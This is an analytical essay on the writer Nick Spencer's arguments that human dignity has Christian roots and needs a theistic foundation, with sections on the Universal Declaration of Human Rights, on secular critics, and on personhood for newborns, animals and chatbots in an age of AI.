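# Nick Spencer on personhood, humanism and artificial intelligence

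## Who Nick Spencer is, and the claim that humanism has Christian roots

Nick Spencer (born 1973) is a British writer on religion and the history of ideas and a Senior Fellow at Theos, a Christian think tank in London. He argues that the modern belief in human dignity developed within Christianity, that Christianity provides the best justification for it, and that genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) may now threaten it. Secular humanists share the belief but dispute both the history and the justification. Materialists, who hold that human beings, including their minds, are wholly physical, dispute his view of what a person is. Others think that a machine could one day be a person.

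Spencer studied English and history at Oxford, worked in commercial and social research, and much later completed a doctorate in political theology at Cambridge. His profile at St John's College, Durham, *Nick Spencer*, describes his "central concern" as the border between theological anthropology (Christian teaching about what a human being is) and the ideas of the person used in science, law and humanism. Rowan Williams, then Archbishop of Canterbury, and Cardinal Cormac Murphy-O'Connor helped to launch the think tank Theos in November 2006. Theos said in *Archbishops help launch new think tank* (2006) that it aimed to "change the climate of opinion" about faith in society. The library catalogue RelBib lists Spencer as director of studies at Theos from 2006 until 2018 (*Spencer, Nick 1973-*). He therefore writes in support of a cause, though even unsympathetic reviewers tend to find him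 fair.

He makes his philosophical case in *The Case for Christian Humanism* (2014), written with the priest and philosopher Angus Ritchie. He is the sole author of *The Evolution of the West* (2016), of *Magisteria* (2023), a history of science and religion, and of a 2021 essay on humanism and AI. He and Hannah Waite, a practical theologian at Theos, wrote *Playing God* (2024), which covers subjects from gene editing to extraterrestrial life. For *The Landscapes of Science and Religion*, Spencer and Waite (2025) interviewed more than a hundred leading thinkers about what "science" and "religion" mean.

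These works share the idea that science and religion meet chiefly over the nature and status of the human. Spencer explains it in *Magisteria*, a post for the International Society for Science and Religion (ISSR). He borrows the term "magisteria", meaning bodies of authoritative teaching, from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who held that those of science and religion never overlap. Spencer thinks they must overlap wherever human beings are the subject, because the words we use to describe ourselves carry values. The Church Fathers, for example, fought astrology because it denied human freedom. In the eighteenth century La Mettrie took Descartes's idea of the animal as a machine and applied it to people. When zoologists in the early twentieth century put Ota Benga, a young Congolese man, on show in a monkey house, a Baptist minister protested that black people were "worthy of being considered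 human beings, with souls". Spencer thinks the evangelicals were right about phrenology, but that Bishop Wilberforce's case against Darwin failed within a decade.

The reviewer for Christianity Today (2023) thought that Spencer looks for a human question beneath every episode "with mixed success". Spencer's later work also qualifies this thesis. According to Jordan (2025), in *Book review*, the *Landscapes* interviews found real conflict in four areas: metaphysics, methodology, anthropology, and public authority and reasoning. Only anthropology is directly about the human. In an interview with Reform (2023), Spencer said only that science and religion overlap "most frequently and most interestingly" on the question of the human, a claim that is easier to defend.

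A *person* is a being with the standing of a "someone", to whom others owe respect for its own sake. People disagree about what gives a being that standing. *Human dignity* is the worth that every human being is supposed to have equally, whatever their abilities or usefulness. *Moral status* is broader than both, because a being has it if its interests count morally in their own right. A dog may therefore have moral status without being a person. The *image of God* is the teaching, from the first chapter of Genesis, that God made human beings in his likeness. Theologians have read that likeness as an ability (usually reason), a task or a relationship. *Christian humanism* is a commitment to human dignity, reason and freedom based on Christian belief, and *secular humanism* is the same commitment without God.

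### Two faces of humanism

Spencer begins his 2021 Engelsberg Ideas essay, *Humanism matters in the age of AI*, by noting that Pope Francis and Rowan Williams both speak warmly of humanism, even though most people think it is anti-religious. He explains this by arguing that humanism has both religious and anti-religious forms, and that the religious form is much older.

Spencer begins with the Renaissance. The *umanista* was a scholar of ancient texts, interested mainly in their grammar and rhetoric, and almost always a sincere Christian. Erasmus is the famous example, but Calvin was one too, and his first published work was a commentary on the Roman philosopher Seneca. The word's meaning later changed. An Irish clergyman edited the first magazine called *The Humanist*, in 1757, which promised its readers all the concerns of human nature, with "now-and-then a little religion". Humanism did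 not become more about dignity than about prose until the later nineteenth century, when people had come to see the Renaissance as a clean break with the Middle Ages (wrongly, in Spencer's view).

The central figure is Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher whose *Humanisme intégral* appeared in 1936. Maritain thought that the ideologies of his day diminished people. Liberalism risked turning them into separate atoms, while socialism and communism risked absorbing them into the collective. Spencer reports that Maritain saw a human being as both an *individual*, who differs from other humans, and a *person*, formed by bonds of love with others. If so, a politics that neglects those bonds or sacrifices the individual to the group leaves out half of what it set out to protect.

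Maritain's ideas fed *personalism*, the movement that put the dignity of the person in relationship at the centre of ethics and politics. They also reached Pope Pius XII, whose talk of dignity and rights in the 1940s made general human rights easier for others to accept. Spencer traces this influence to post-war Christian Democracy, the founding of the European Economic Community and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. (He lists Spain among the homes of post-war Christian Democracy, which is odd because Franco ruled it until 1975.) *The Christian origins of human rights*, his earlier article in Prospect (2016), explains the political background. Catholics had hoped that the far right would shelter them from communism, but they found its terms unacceptable and took up dignity as a defence against both. Ireland wrote dignity into its constitution in 1937.

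Humanism's anti-religious side comes from Auguste Comte, the French founder of sociology, who set up a "religion of humanity" that worshipped mankind. The biologist Thomas Huxley called it "Catholicism minus Christianity". Its rituals did not catch on in Protestant Britain, but a gentler version did in the late Victorian ethical societies, which took in people who had lost their faith but wanted to keep its morals, ceremonies and company. By 1900 F.J. Gould, who co-founded the Rationalist Press Association, wrote that humanism was "actually displacing Theism". The two sorts of humanist still got on well enough in 1944 for the BBC to give each of them airtime. After the war they grew more hostile to each other, most of all in Catholic countries, where humanist associations fought the Church over abortion, marriage and divorce. Spencer admits that this does not explain why anti-religious humanism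 also flourished in Britain, where Catholicism was weaker.

The essay's own dates only partly support the claim that humanism's religious form came first. The claim holds for the idea of human dignity, which is medieval at the latest. It is weaker for the word "humanism". Erasmus was a humanist in the sense that he studied classical prose. Gould was using the word for a commitment to the human, as a rival to religion, a generation before Maritain's book, so Maritain was reclaiming it at least as much as inheriting it.

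Spencer ends the essay by looking to the future. He thinks most humanists of either kind would endorse dignity, rights, rationality, morality and freedom. Populists and authoritarian governments threaten these values, but he says those threats "pale into insignificance" beside the potential danger from genetic engineering and AI, which may let us "edit or remake humanity altogether". He therefore argues that the two humanisms should heal their split. He offers little support for ranking the dangers this way beyond Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* and a remark by the astronomer Martin Rees that our artificial descendants might have only an "algorithmic understanding" of human emotions. The case for an alliance can still hold without that ranking, since it needs only the shared values and some real threat to them.

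### *The Evolution of the West*

The 2016 book makes the wider claim that Western values grew out of Christianity. Its twelve chapters cover topics including dignity, the rule of law, science, welfare and capitalism. The first chapter relies on *Inventing the Individual* (2014) by Larry Siedentop, a political philosopher who approved of secular liberalism. Spencer had already discussed Siedentop's argument at length in MercatorNet's *Why the West is different*.

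The argument starts with the ancient household, where the father was magistrate and priest and a person's worth depended on their place. The Roman jurist Gaius could determine anyone's status by asking whether they were free or unfree, a citizen or a foreigner, and the head of a family or under someone else's power. Paul's preaching broke the link between worth and social place, because a God who could be present in any believer gave every human being an identity that came before their social role. The effects came slowly. Monks lived under rules they had chosen to accept. In 792 Charlemagne took oaths of allegiance from everyone, including slaves, in languages they could understand, which Spencer says would have made no more sense in antiquity than asking a packhorse to swear. Canon lawyers later built a legal system on the premise that all souls stand equally under judgement. Spencer thinks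 it "highly doubtful" that anyone in the early Middle Ages intended women's rights or legal equality as we know them.

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Moore (2016), in *Christianity and the making of the West*, praised its even-handedness and quoted Spencer's advice that Christians who imagine their forebears campaigned for democracy and rights "should spend some time reading the Christians of the past." The Sea of Faith Network's review, *The Evolution of the West by Nick Spencer*, judged it subtle history and not a "revamped form of apologetics". Whyte (2016), in *Weighed in the balance*, thought it made a good case but was fragmented and at times repetitious. The sharpest criticism came in Public Discourse, an American journal sympathetic to the thesis. Its reviewer called the book uneven and objected that Spencer too casually sets aside human rationality, a ground for dignity that believers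 and unbelievers could both claim.

### Does the Declaration bear him out?

The 2021 essay supports its claim about the Universal Declaration by counting one use of "individual", five of "person" and three of "personality". The count is correct for the English text, but the way the words are used gives Spencer less support. "Human person" occurs only once, in the preamble's phrase "the dignity and worth of the human person", which restates what the United Nations Charter had affirmed in 1945. The other four uses of "person" are ordinary legal English: the country to which a person belongs, security of person, a person before the law, and "any State, group or person". "Personality" supports him better, because all three uses concern its development. Article 29 adds that this development is possible only in the community, which is very close to Maritain's view. So perhaps four of the eight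 uses of "person" and "personality" could carry the personalist sense, and only one clearly ties the person to other people.

The count does not hold in French. The text in the United Nations' *Déclaration universelle des droits de l'homme* (2015) uses "individu" or its plural six times. It gives the rights to life, to a nationality and to free expression to "tout individu", where the English has "everyone". "L'individu" is also the subject of Article 29, the most Maritain-like sentence in the document. The French repeatedly uses "toute personne" too, simply to mean "everyone", so counts like these mostly reflect idiom.

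The people involved give Spencer better evidence. In a review of a book by the historian Samuel Moyn, Spencer credits the Declaration's personalist language to Charles Malik, a Lebanese Christian who helped to draft it. Moyn also holds that Christians brought "the human person" into the UN's founding documents. But Malik worked with others, including the Chinese philosopher Peng Chun Chang, who drew on Confucian thought and wanted a text that people of any religion or none could accept. Moyn's history is also unflattering to the Church, because it connects the Catholic turn to rights with conservatism more than with the legacy of 1789, as a critic of his explains in The Immanent Frame's *All churches have heretics* (2015). The critic finds Moyn's picture of the Church "accurate, but incomplete", though neither of them doubts that personalism mattered to that turn.

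### The rival history

Secular writers trace humanist values to other sources. The philosopher A.C. Grayling and the historian Jonathan Israel credit the Enlightenment, and Israel calls it "deeply mistaken" to label European values as essentially Christian. Organised humanists often look further back, to classical Greece, ancient India and Confucian China. The historian Tom Holland disputed these ancient origins in *Theos Annual Lecture 2022* (Holland, 2022), arguing that ancient sceptics resemble modern humanists in the way that pterosaurs resemble bats, with similar features but no line of descent between them. He traces the right to the necessities of life to canon lawyers, who had concluded by 1200 that a starving man who stole from the rich was only taking what he was owed.

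That works well against Epicurus, who believed in gods and demanded sacrifices for his own holy body, but less well against the Stoics. Seneca told a friend to treat his slaves as fellow human beings. Christians, including Calvin, went on reading Seneca for centuries, and convergent evolution is the wrong model when one tradition passes ideas to another.

Spencer concedes in the Prospect article that rights are hard to trace back to biblical ethics, that talk of rights "only came of age" in the revolutions of the Enlightenment, and that the churches, above all the Catholic Church, then opposed them for much of the following century. The 2021 essay leaves this opposition out, which makes its story smoother. Given these concessions, his claim is that Christianity prepared the way for values that its institutions then often resisted. That is plausible but hard to test, since there is no Europe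 without Christianity to compare. The secular and Christian accounts may also both place the origins of human rights too early. Shortall and Steinmetz-Jenkins point out in *Christianity and Human Rights Reconsidered* that the two accounts share an emphasis on long historical roots, and Moyn has argued elsewhere that human rights became a mass cause only in the 1970s.

Even if Spencer is right about all of this, the origin of a value does not show what justifies it. Chemistry grew out of alchemy, but no chemist needs alchemy to be true. A secular humanist can accept every step from Paul to Malik and reply that Christians happened to discover something whose justification doesn't depend on Christianity. The history does refute the view that dignity and Christianity are inherently opposed, which is mostly what Spencer uses it for.

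He also knows that it cannot do more, because in the Prospect article he changes the argument. He writes that Christianity and human rights are cousins, but that "only Christianity has a compelling reason why" human beings have such worth. He retells a story from the UNESCO discussions of the 1940s, in which someone marvelled that champions of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights and was told that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Spencer accepts that this silence did not stop the Declaration. But he worries that courts and campaigners now rely on the Declaration for far more than its drafters did, and that people who have lost the reason for a value may find it harder to defend. That is a prediction about how long the value will last, and it could come true even if the Christian reason were false. To show that the Christian reason is good, and better than anyone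 else's, he needs an argument about what human beings are, which he and Ritchie had attempted two years earlier.

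## Does human dignity need God?

Ritchie and Spencer argue in *The Case for Christian Humanism* that three of humanism's central beliefs are more secure if God exists than if humans are solely the product of evolution without God. The beliefs are that human reason is reliable, that some things are objectively right or wrong, and that every human being has dignity. The report's moral argument condenses a 2012 book by Ritchie, so the details may not be Spencer's alone.

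They argue that atheism cannot support what humanists believe, and so "saws through the branch on which humanism sits". They do not think that atheists are less moral or less rational than Christians. They admit that atheist humanists have sometimes led the way in securing human dignity over the last half century, and they dismiss the warning that without Christianity we will plunge back into the Gulag. They do not argue that Christianity is true, so they can show at most that humanist beliefs would have better support if it were. How much that is worth depends on how likely one thinks Christianity is to be true.

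### Whose humanism?

Their definition of humanism comes from the Amsterdam Declaration, which the International Humanist and Ethical Union, a worldwide federation of humanist groups, adopted in 2002 and still used in 2014. They think Christians could sign most of its seven points, including those on human rights, free inquiry, care for future generations and the value of the arts. They also note that the declaration omits the words "not theistic", which the federation had used in a 1991 statement.

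The overlap is real, but their Christian version of the Declaration exaggerates it. The original affirms the "worth, dignity and autonomy" of the individual, and Ritchie and Spencer drop "autonomy". They also leave out the original's description of morality as "needing no external sanction". They discuss that phrase later, taking it partly as a dig at believers who behave well for the sake of heaven, and concede that some believers deserve it. In *The Case for Christian Humanism*, a reply to their critics, Ritchie and Spencer (2014) acknowledged that Andrew Copson, chief executive of the British Humanist Association, had called the report a "land grab".

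Their choice of opponent is also open to question. Stephen Law, a philosopher who wrote a popular defence of humanism, had warned other humanists a few months earlier not to tie their position to naturalism, roughly the view that the natural world is all there is. Law (2014), in *Secular humanism don't define it as*, thought that doing so would give critics a "cupboard full of stock philosophical objections". An atheist may believe, for example, in moral truths that no science could discover. Raymond Tallis, whose work The Philosopher discusses, is a humanist who rejects both supernatural and naturalist accounts of human beings. An argument that evolution is not a complete explanation does not refute humanists like these, although they still need some account of how we know what we know.

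### Reason

Humanists trust reason to give them "reliable knowledge of the world and ourselves", in the Declaration's phrase. Ritchie and Spencer take their argument about it from the Oxford philosopher Ralph Walker:

1. Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures to survive and reproduce.
2. This explains why our senses are fairly accurate, and why we reason well about simple matters on which our ancestors' lives depended.
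3. It does not explain why we reason well about physics, philosophy or evolution itself, since nobody's survival depended on those.
4. Without God, our success in these subjects is therefore an enormous coincidence, and we should not accept enormous coincidences when a better explanation is available.
5. A good God would want creatures who could find the truth, and could use evolution to produce them, so if God exists there is no coincidence.

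They do not dispute evolutionary biology. They also separate their question from whether we are justified in trusting reason, and they think we are, because any argument against reason has to use it. This concession weakens their argument more than they seem to notice. If atheists are justified in trusting reason, they lack only an explanation of why it works, and they can safely trust it without one. Spencer and Ritchie (2014) conflate the two questions in *Siblings divided by a common language*, a short version for the Church Times, when they write that atheism cannot explain "why human reason should be trusted".

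Law has answered a similar argument by the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga. In work covered by Heythrop College's *The Rationality of Religious And Other Belief Systems*, Law argues that the content of a belief is conceptually linked to the behaviour it produces. If a belief regularly sends a thirsty animal south, where the only water is, it is probably the belief that the water is to the south. If so, natural selection cannot favour useful behaviour without favouring true beliefs too. When a reader suggested that parasites might have given us many false beliefs, Law (2014) replied in *My response to Theos essay claiming* that widespread false belief would probably stop the host from doing what benefits the parasite.

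Ritchie and Spencer have already granted this for simple matters, but they deny that it extends to theory. A secular humanist who commented on their article in The Tablet pointed to reason's success in science. They had anticipated this point, arguing that reason's success shows we are right to trust it but does not explain why it succeeds.

A better secular answer starts from the Declaration's view that reliable knowledge comes from "a continuing process of observation, evaluation and revision". On this account, people never had a faculty that perceived the truth about physics directly. They were wrong about physics for most of history and did better once they had writing, mathematics, instruments and rivals eager to find their mistakes. All of these build on abilities, such as counting and drawing inferences, that could well have helped our ancestors. It is still remarkable that the universe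 is simple enough for us to understand, but that is a much smaller coincidence than the one in the argument.

Some atheists feel the problem too. Thomas Nagel, in *Mind and Cosmos*, suggests that the universe has a purpose although nobody intends it. Ritchie and Spencer object that a purpose needs an agent or a mechanism to carry it out, and that Nagel supplies neither.

Many theists also face a difficulty, because they explain suffering by saying that God may have good reasons for it that we cannot know. Law asks how they can then be sure that God has no good reason to deceive us. In his analogy, Sally drew a ball from an urn and lied if it was black. Anyone who learns this, but has no idea how many of the balls were black, can no longer trust anything she said. The objection doesn't apply to theists who explain suffering in some other way. The 2014 report does not discuss suffering, so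 it is hard to tell whether the objection applies to its authors.

### Moral truth

Humanists also speak of rights, and of a "duty of care to all of humanity". Ritchie and Spencer think this language needs moral realism, the view that moral questions have objectively right answers, which we discover rather than invent. An atheist who accepts moral realism has to explain how evolved creatures came to know those answers. Ritchie and Spencer consider this harder than explaining how we came to know physics, because what is right often differs from what spreads our genes. Dawkins writes that we can pull ourselves up by our bootstraps and choose to protect the weak. They reply that he describes moral reasoning well but does not explain why it would be accurate.

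One explanation is co-operation. Groups whose members help each other tend to do better, and helping each other is also good, so evolution could have steered us towards at least some moral truths. They examine this idea as presented by the American writer Sam Harris, who believes that the well-being of conscious creatures is the only value. They answer him with two thought experiments from Robert Nozick. In the first, a machine could give us perfect experiences for life. Most people would refuse to be plugged in, so we must value something besides experience. In the second, superbeings would gain vast happiness from eating us, and Harris accepts that it would be ethical to sacrifice our species to them.

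They call his answer "chilling", and it leaves no room for inviolable dignity. But it discredits only Harris's theory of value, which the explanation from co-operation does not need. Someone who thinks fairness and loyalty are good in themselves can also believe that evolution gave us a rough feel for them. Reasoning could then have taken us further, for instance by making us ask why a stranger's pain should matter less than a cousin's. If evolved reason is reliable in other abstract subjects, it is not so mysterious that it should also work in ethics, so the moral argument depends heavily on the argument about reason.

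Other atheists think that basic moral truths need no further ground. Copan, in *God naturalism morality*, quotes the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who calls it "bedrock" that wife-beating and child abuse are evil. Nielsen finds this more reasonable to believe than any sceptical theory that casts doubt on it. Ritchie and Spencer could agree, since they are asking how we know such things, not whether we do. But if Nielsen is right, a humanist who cannot answer their question has no reason to be less sure that child abuse is wrong.

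An atheist can also give up moral realism. Simon Blackburn treats moral claims as expressions of our attitudes. He adds that we judge even imaginary societies by the attitudes we actually have, so we condemn torture in a society that approves of it. Ritchie and Spencer object that if our present attitudes are the standard, we cannot admit that we may have blind spots, as the Victorians did about women in public life. But if the standard changes with our attitudes, they argue, torture becomes acceptable as soon as we all approve of it.

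A position between the two is possible because we already value being better informed and less selfish. We can suspect that a wiser person would reject some of our views, perhaps on eating meat, without counting every change as progress. Philippa Foot, an atheist whom they quote, thought that no theory of this kind could give substance to telling a Nazi "we are right, and you are wrong". Philosophers still disagree about whether she was right.

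Their own account begins with God's nature, which is self-giving love. God made people able to recognise and return that love, so conscience gives us a real, if damaged, view of the good. They reject the idea that God makes things good just by commanding them, and describe love as "intrinsically good, not simply good because God has declared it to be so". This avoids making goodness depend on arbitrary commands, but an atheist can also say that love is intrinsically good. God might still explain how we came to know that love is good, though this is a weaker claim than saying that God makes it good. Elsewhere in the same chapter they seem to want the stronger claim, that love has ultimate value because it is what God is like.

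### Dignity

Ritchie and Spencer base their account of dignity on the claim that a thing has worth because someone values it, not because it is useful or rare. For example, a child's battered teddy bear is precious though useless, while a heap of fly-tipped rubbish is worthless even though it is unique. They argue that God values every human being fully and permanently, so all have equal and permanent worth. They also say that people bear God's image because he values them, which reverses the usual reading that he values them because they bear his image.

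They think two secular alternatives fail. Followers of Kant base dignity on the ability to reason and choose, which some human beings never have and others lose. Other humanists treat dignity as a "useful myth", which works as well as a fact if enough people believe it. The authors admit that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has worked more or less like this, but argue that a myth has no influence on people who do not believe it. The legal scholar Michael Perry shares their doubts. His essay on the morality of human rights sets out a religious ground for it and explains why one might be sceptical of any secular one. Perry (2007) also criticises the secular ground that John Finnis proposed.

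Copson objected to the Christian reason itself. In Christian Today's *Christians should be more humanist says Theos... but humanists don't agree*, he said that taking dignity seriously because we are children of God is "inescapably a non-humanist attitude". Spencer replied that the report is "in defence of humanism". Copson is right that a secular humanist cannot use this reason, but the report makes the same point.

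Their account of worth has a deeper problem. If things have worth because someone values them, then human love gives worth too, and God's love differs in that it reaches everyone and never ends. Such worth is also not inherent, although the Universal Declaration uses the phrase "inherent dignity". And they reject Blackburn's theory for making value depend on attitudes, which their own account does too. They could say that God loves human beings for what they are, but then dignity would come from what human beings are, and an atheist could point to that too. If God's love responds to nothing in us, we still need to know why we should value whatever God values.

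So "because God loves us" may only replace one question with another. A contributor to the legal blog Balkinization argued in *Religion and human rights II* (2007) that theists and atheists both commit themselves to human rights by an act of faith, either in a certain kind of God or in the intrinsic value of human beings. But a God who loves everyone would explain why dignity extends to everyone, which the atheist has to assume.

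In an article of his own for Premier Christianity, Ritchie reports that Law denies that human beings have a unique dignity just by being human, which is part of what he and Spencer want to explain. He adds that the Amsterdam Declaration makes Law uncomfortable because it singles out human beings. Ritchie thinks Law's view supports the Christian case, and it does support that case against a humanist who wants dignity for humans alone. But human rights require only that all human beings have equal worth, which they could have even if some animals had great worth too.

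### Pope Leo and Edward Harcourt

The dispute came up again in May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. It contains the word "dignity" 100 times, according to Fordham Now's *Fordham papal expert unpacks Pope Leo's encyclical on AI*. A commentator in National Catholic Register's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) found that its Christian humanism emphasizes humanism more than revelation. Leo still bases human dignity on the belief that God created us in his image.

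In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, the philosopher Edward Harcourt welcomes the Pope's defence of humanity but rejects its religious foundation. He refuses to choose between Catholic doctrine and the view that humans are machines, a view he thinks is risky if AI turns out to be the more powerful machine. He relies on a paper by Cora Diamond about why we do not eat people. If we objected only to killing, it would be acceptable to eat people who had already died, and nobody thinks it is. We do not see people as food. We also give one another names that tie us to families, treat dead bodies with solemnity, and find dementia tragic, whereas a robot that has stopped working is rubbish. Harcourt believes that these "modes of response" are part of our biology, and that religions and ethical theories are later attempts to give them definite shape.

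This is a stronger secular position than the two that Ritchie and Spencer attack. It covers infants and people with dementia, because we respond to them as human whatever they can do. It also doesn't depend on our agreeing to keep up a myth, since nobody decides to see a corpse as more than meat. Harcourt, Ritchie and Spencer all think that human worth has more to do with how others respond to us than with our abilities, but they disagree about whether God's response has to come first.

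History poses a problem for Harcourt. Ritchie and Spencer insist that it is not "natural or obvious" to see dignity in all humans everywhere, and Roman law supports this. The secular humanist who wrote to The Tablet had proposed empathy as the basis of dignity, and another reader asked whose empathy counts when two people feel it for different groups. Harcourt faces a similar question, and he accepts that hostile ideologies can weaken our sense of each other's specialness. He could fairly reply that doctrine has been no more reliable, since Christians used the Bible to defend slavery.

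### Can the two humanisms be allies?

Spencer's call in Engelsberg Ideas for religious and secular humanists to heal their split marks a change in emphasis more than in position. It is consistent with the claim, seven years earlier, that atheism undermines humanism, because people can share a commitment and disagree about its grounds, as a Quaker and a utilitarian might oppose the same war. Ritchie and Spencer already said in 2014 that questions about foundations need not prevent collaboration, and they quoted Babu Gogineni, the atheist director of the international humanist federation, who thought that freedom and human values mattered more than atheism.

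Spencer is recruiting secular humanists as allies, but the 2014 report warns that humanism without good foundations risks an "imperceptibly slow decay", which gives him reason to expect their commitment to weaken. The alliance can still be sensible if the decay is slow and the threat from AI and genetic engineering is near. But if secular humanists dependably defend dignity for generations, the warning will look mistaken.

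The alliance is likely to hold best against people who reject dignity altogether, and worst on questions whose answers depend on why people have dignity. Ritchie and Spencer list laws that allow euthanasia for children among the signs that equal dignity is fraying. The secular humanist in The Tablet thought that treating people with degenerative diseases with dignity might include assisted dying, if they had wanted it. Both sides meant to defend dignity, but decisions about editing embryos, or about what we owe to intelligent machines, will probably divide them in the same way, because they will have to say who has dignity and why.

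## What makes someone a person: abilities or relationships?

Decisions about embryos and intelligent machines depend on who counts as a person. In *Playing God*, Spencer and Waite compare two answers, which Christopher Harding describes in *At the crossroads of religion and science*, his review of the book in Engelsberg Ideas. On the *capacity account*, a being is a person because of what it can do, such as make tools, be aware of itself or tell right from wrong. On the *relational account*, a being is a person through relationships of love and communication with others.

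Spencer and Waite lean towards the relational account. In his *Book review* (2024) for the Church Times, the theologian Keith Ward reports their conclusion that humans deserve respect not just for their intelligence but also because they "find their purpose and fulfilment in love". They do not offer this as a complete theory, and McKee (2024), in *Nick Spencer and Hannah Waite*, quotes them as saying that single answers to the question of what a human is "are almost always inadequate".

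### Language and love

The capacity account does not easily single out human beings, because animals share some of the relevant abilities. Turner (2023), in *Will We Really Know Them When We See Them?*, points out that crows use tools, orcas plan their hunts together and elephants mourn their dead. According to Smart's summary in *Should humans embrace the challenge of "playing God"?*, Spencer and Waite accept that if personhood rests on intelligence or empathy, some animals may well be persons.

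According to Harding, their alternative draws on three Christian ideas: God creates the world by speaking, Jesus uses words with unusual authority, and the Trinity is one God in three "persons" (Father, Son and Holy Spirit). The Trinity matters because its persons exist only in relation to each other, as the Father is a father only because there is a Son.

The next part of the argument is about human language. Many animals signal to each other, but people can also discuss what is false, what happened last year and what might never happen. They can therefore make promises, hold each other responsible and imagine another person's life. In a passage that Smart quotes, Spencer and Waite write that language lets humans "create and enter a new world of shared understanding", which includes moral obligation and love. In this account, persons emerge from the relationships that this shared world makes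 possible.

Smart also quotes the line that I am a person because others speak to me, attend to me and have "loved [me] into actual existence". It comes almost word for word from Rowan Williams's lecture on the person and the individual, which Theos (2012) published. Williams took the idea partly from Vladimir Lossky, a Russian theologian who argued in 1955 that no list of facts about someone captures what makes them a person. The relational account is thus a shared idea in modern theology, and Maritain's personalism is closely related to it.

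### The body and mind uploading

Relationships also depend on bodies. In a sentence that Harding quotes, Spencer and Waite write that we have "a particular and fragile presence in the material world", and that all our thought and knowledge rest on it. An infant, for example, learns to speak among people it depends on for food and comfort. Smart reports that Spencer and Waite use this point against both sides in the argument over AI, since both overlook the body. Some people expect machines to surpass us because they process information better, and others say that machines can never be human because they have no soul.

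The same point is an argument against uploading people to computers. *Spiritual Silicon* (Waite and Spencer, 2022) had already mentioned "techno-utopians" who imagine moving themselves into an eternal virtual existence. This assumes that a person is essentially a pattern of thought, which a computer could run as well as a brain. If our thinking depends on living in a vulnerable body among other people, a copy without a body would lose much of what made the original human.

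Spencer and Waite find the same mistake among Christians, who often slip into an "implicit dualism" that treats the soul much as transhumanists treat the uploaded mind. Orthodox Christianity does teach that God will raise whole people, bodies included, into a transformed community, but the tradition may be less positive about the body than Spencer and Waite suggest. Edwards suggests in *The Fathers, Computers and Us* that early Christian writers may have valued embodiment, memory and emotion less than modern ones do.

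Resurrection also weakens the case against uploading. If God can give a dead person a new and transformed body, then a person can survive the loss of the old one. A transhumanist may ask why the person could not also survive in a robot body. Spencer and Waite have a good objection to life as a disembodied program, but they need a different one to life in a robot. Perhaps they could argue that God can preserve someone's identity, while an engineer can only copy it.

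They also acknowledge that the Christian hope of transformation has to avoid two problems raised by the novelist Julian Barnes. He thought that an endless extension of earthly life would pale after a few hundred years, but also that nobody could bear to become someone else.

### Playing God well

Spencer and Waite care a great deal about human fragility, but they think warning scientists against "playing God" has no place in these debates. In his own article for the London Institute for Contemporary Christianity, *Why we should be ‘playing God’*, Spencer calls humans "a God-playing species". In Genesis, God has humans name the animals and rule the earth, and in the Gospels the wind and sea obey Christ. Spencer argues that although every species changes its surroundings, humans have a responsibility to act on God's behalf because they are "uniquely communicative, imaginative, reflective, and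 moral".

Spencer and Waite, quoted by McKee, say the question is then "what kind of god we should seek to imitate". Spencer's answer is a God who uses power for the good of others and of our shared home. Longer lives and more leisure may be good, but he thinks people find fulfilment only in relationships.

On this reading, the image of God is a task, which Spencer says humans have because of their abilities. Newborns have none of these abilities, so people's worth cannot come from the task. His position is consistent if people's worth comes from their relationships and their abilities determine what they are responsible for.

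Imitating a loving God gives less guidance about when to stop. A reader of Spencer's article asked whether we should sometimes refrain, even with good intentions, because fallible people can't be trusted with such power. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to protect them from a strain of HIV. He could have said he was acting for their good. Imitating a loving God rules out selfish uses of gene editing, but a well-meaning scientist could follow that principle and still use a technique that is too risky.

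AI raises a different problem for the idea of a task. Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether a superintelligent machine that looked after the earth better than we do would be a better image of God. Our record on factory farming and the climate suggests that doing better would not be hard. He answers that the human vocation includes bringing creation into a loving relationship with God, which takes more than competence. Spencer could say the same, since he makes love the standard for playing God well.

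### Four cases

The two accounts lead to different conclusions about the personhood of a newborn, someone with advanced dementia, a chimpanzee and a chatbot that someone has talked to every day for years. The comparison below illustrates these differences, but its conclusions are not Spencer and Waite's.

| | Capacity account | Relational account |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | No, unless potential counts, because it cannot yet reason or reflect on itself | Yes, because its family talk to it and love it |
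| Person with advanced dementia | No, if reason and self-awareness have gone, unless past abilities count | Yes, because others still care for them and share a history with them |
| Chimpanzee | Perhaps, because it uses tools and shows some self-awareness | Probably not, because it has close bonds but no language for sharing meaning |
| Chatbot | Yes, if performance is enough; no, if a person must be aware | Unclear, because the user may love it but it may not be able to love anyone |

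Most people will dislike a result that ranks a chimpanzee above a newborn. People who base personhood on abilities can count potential abilities too, but a fertilised egg has the same potential as a newborn, and many who hold this view do not want to call the egg a person.

The relational account gives more attractive answers, but it seems to apply different tests to different cases. It includes the newborn because others speak to it, but excludes the chimpanzee because it does not speak. If being spoken to is enough, chimpanzees and dogs would also count as persons, since their keepers and owners talk to them. If a person has to be able to speak, language is one more capacity, and the newborn lacks it. One could reply that a newborn belongs to a kind of creature that normally learns to speak. That gives the right answer, but it relies on human nature more than on anyone's relationships.

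Chatbots make this problem worse because they produce fluent language, and so do better on the language test than a chimpanzee or a newborn. Spencer and Waite can deny that a chatbot uses language in their sense, since shared understanding requires both parties to understand. That reply depends on whether a machine could be conscious.

Excluding chimpanzees from personhood matters less than it may seem, because they can have moral status without being persons. Jowitt (2021) quotes a New York judge, Eugene Fahey, who thought it arguable that a chimpanzee is not a person but had "no doubt that it is not merely a thing". In 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two against a similar claim on behalf of an elephant. The legal argument is about whether an animal can be a person, but Fahey's middle position is possible in morality, and Ward lists respect for all life among the book's concerns.

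### Whose relationships count?

If only human relationships count, personhood depends partly on luck. An old man who has outlived his friends would be less of a person than someone with a large family, and an abandoned baby might not be a person at all. A secular defender could count past relationships too, since the old man learned to speak from somebody and even the baby spent months in its mother's body. But chimpanzees also have mothers, so having had one doesn't distinguish humans from them.

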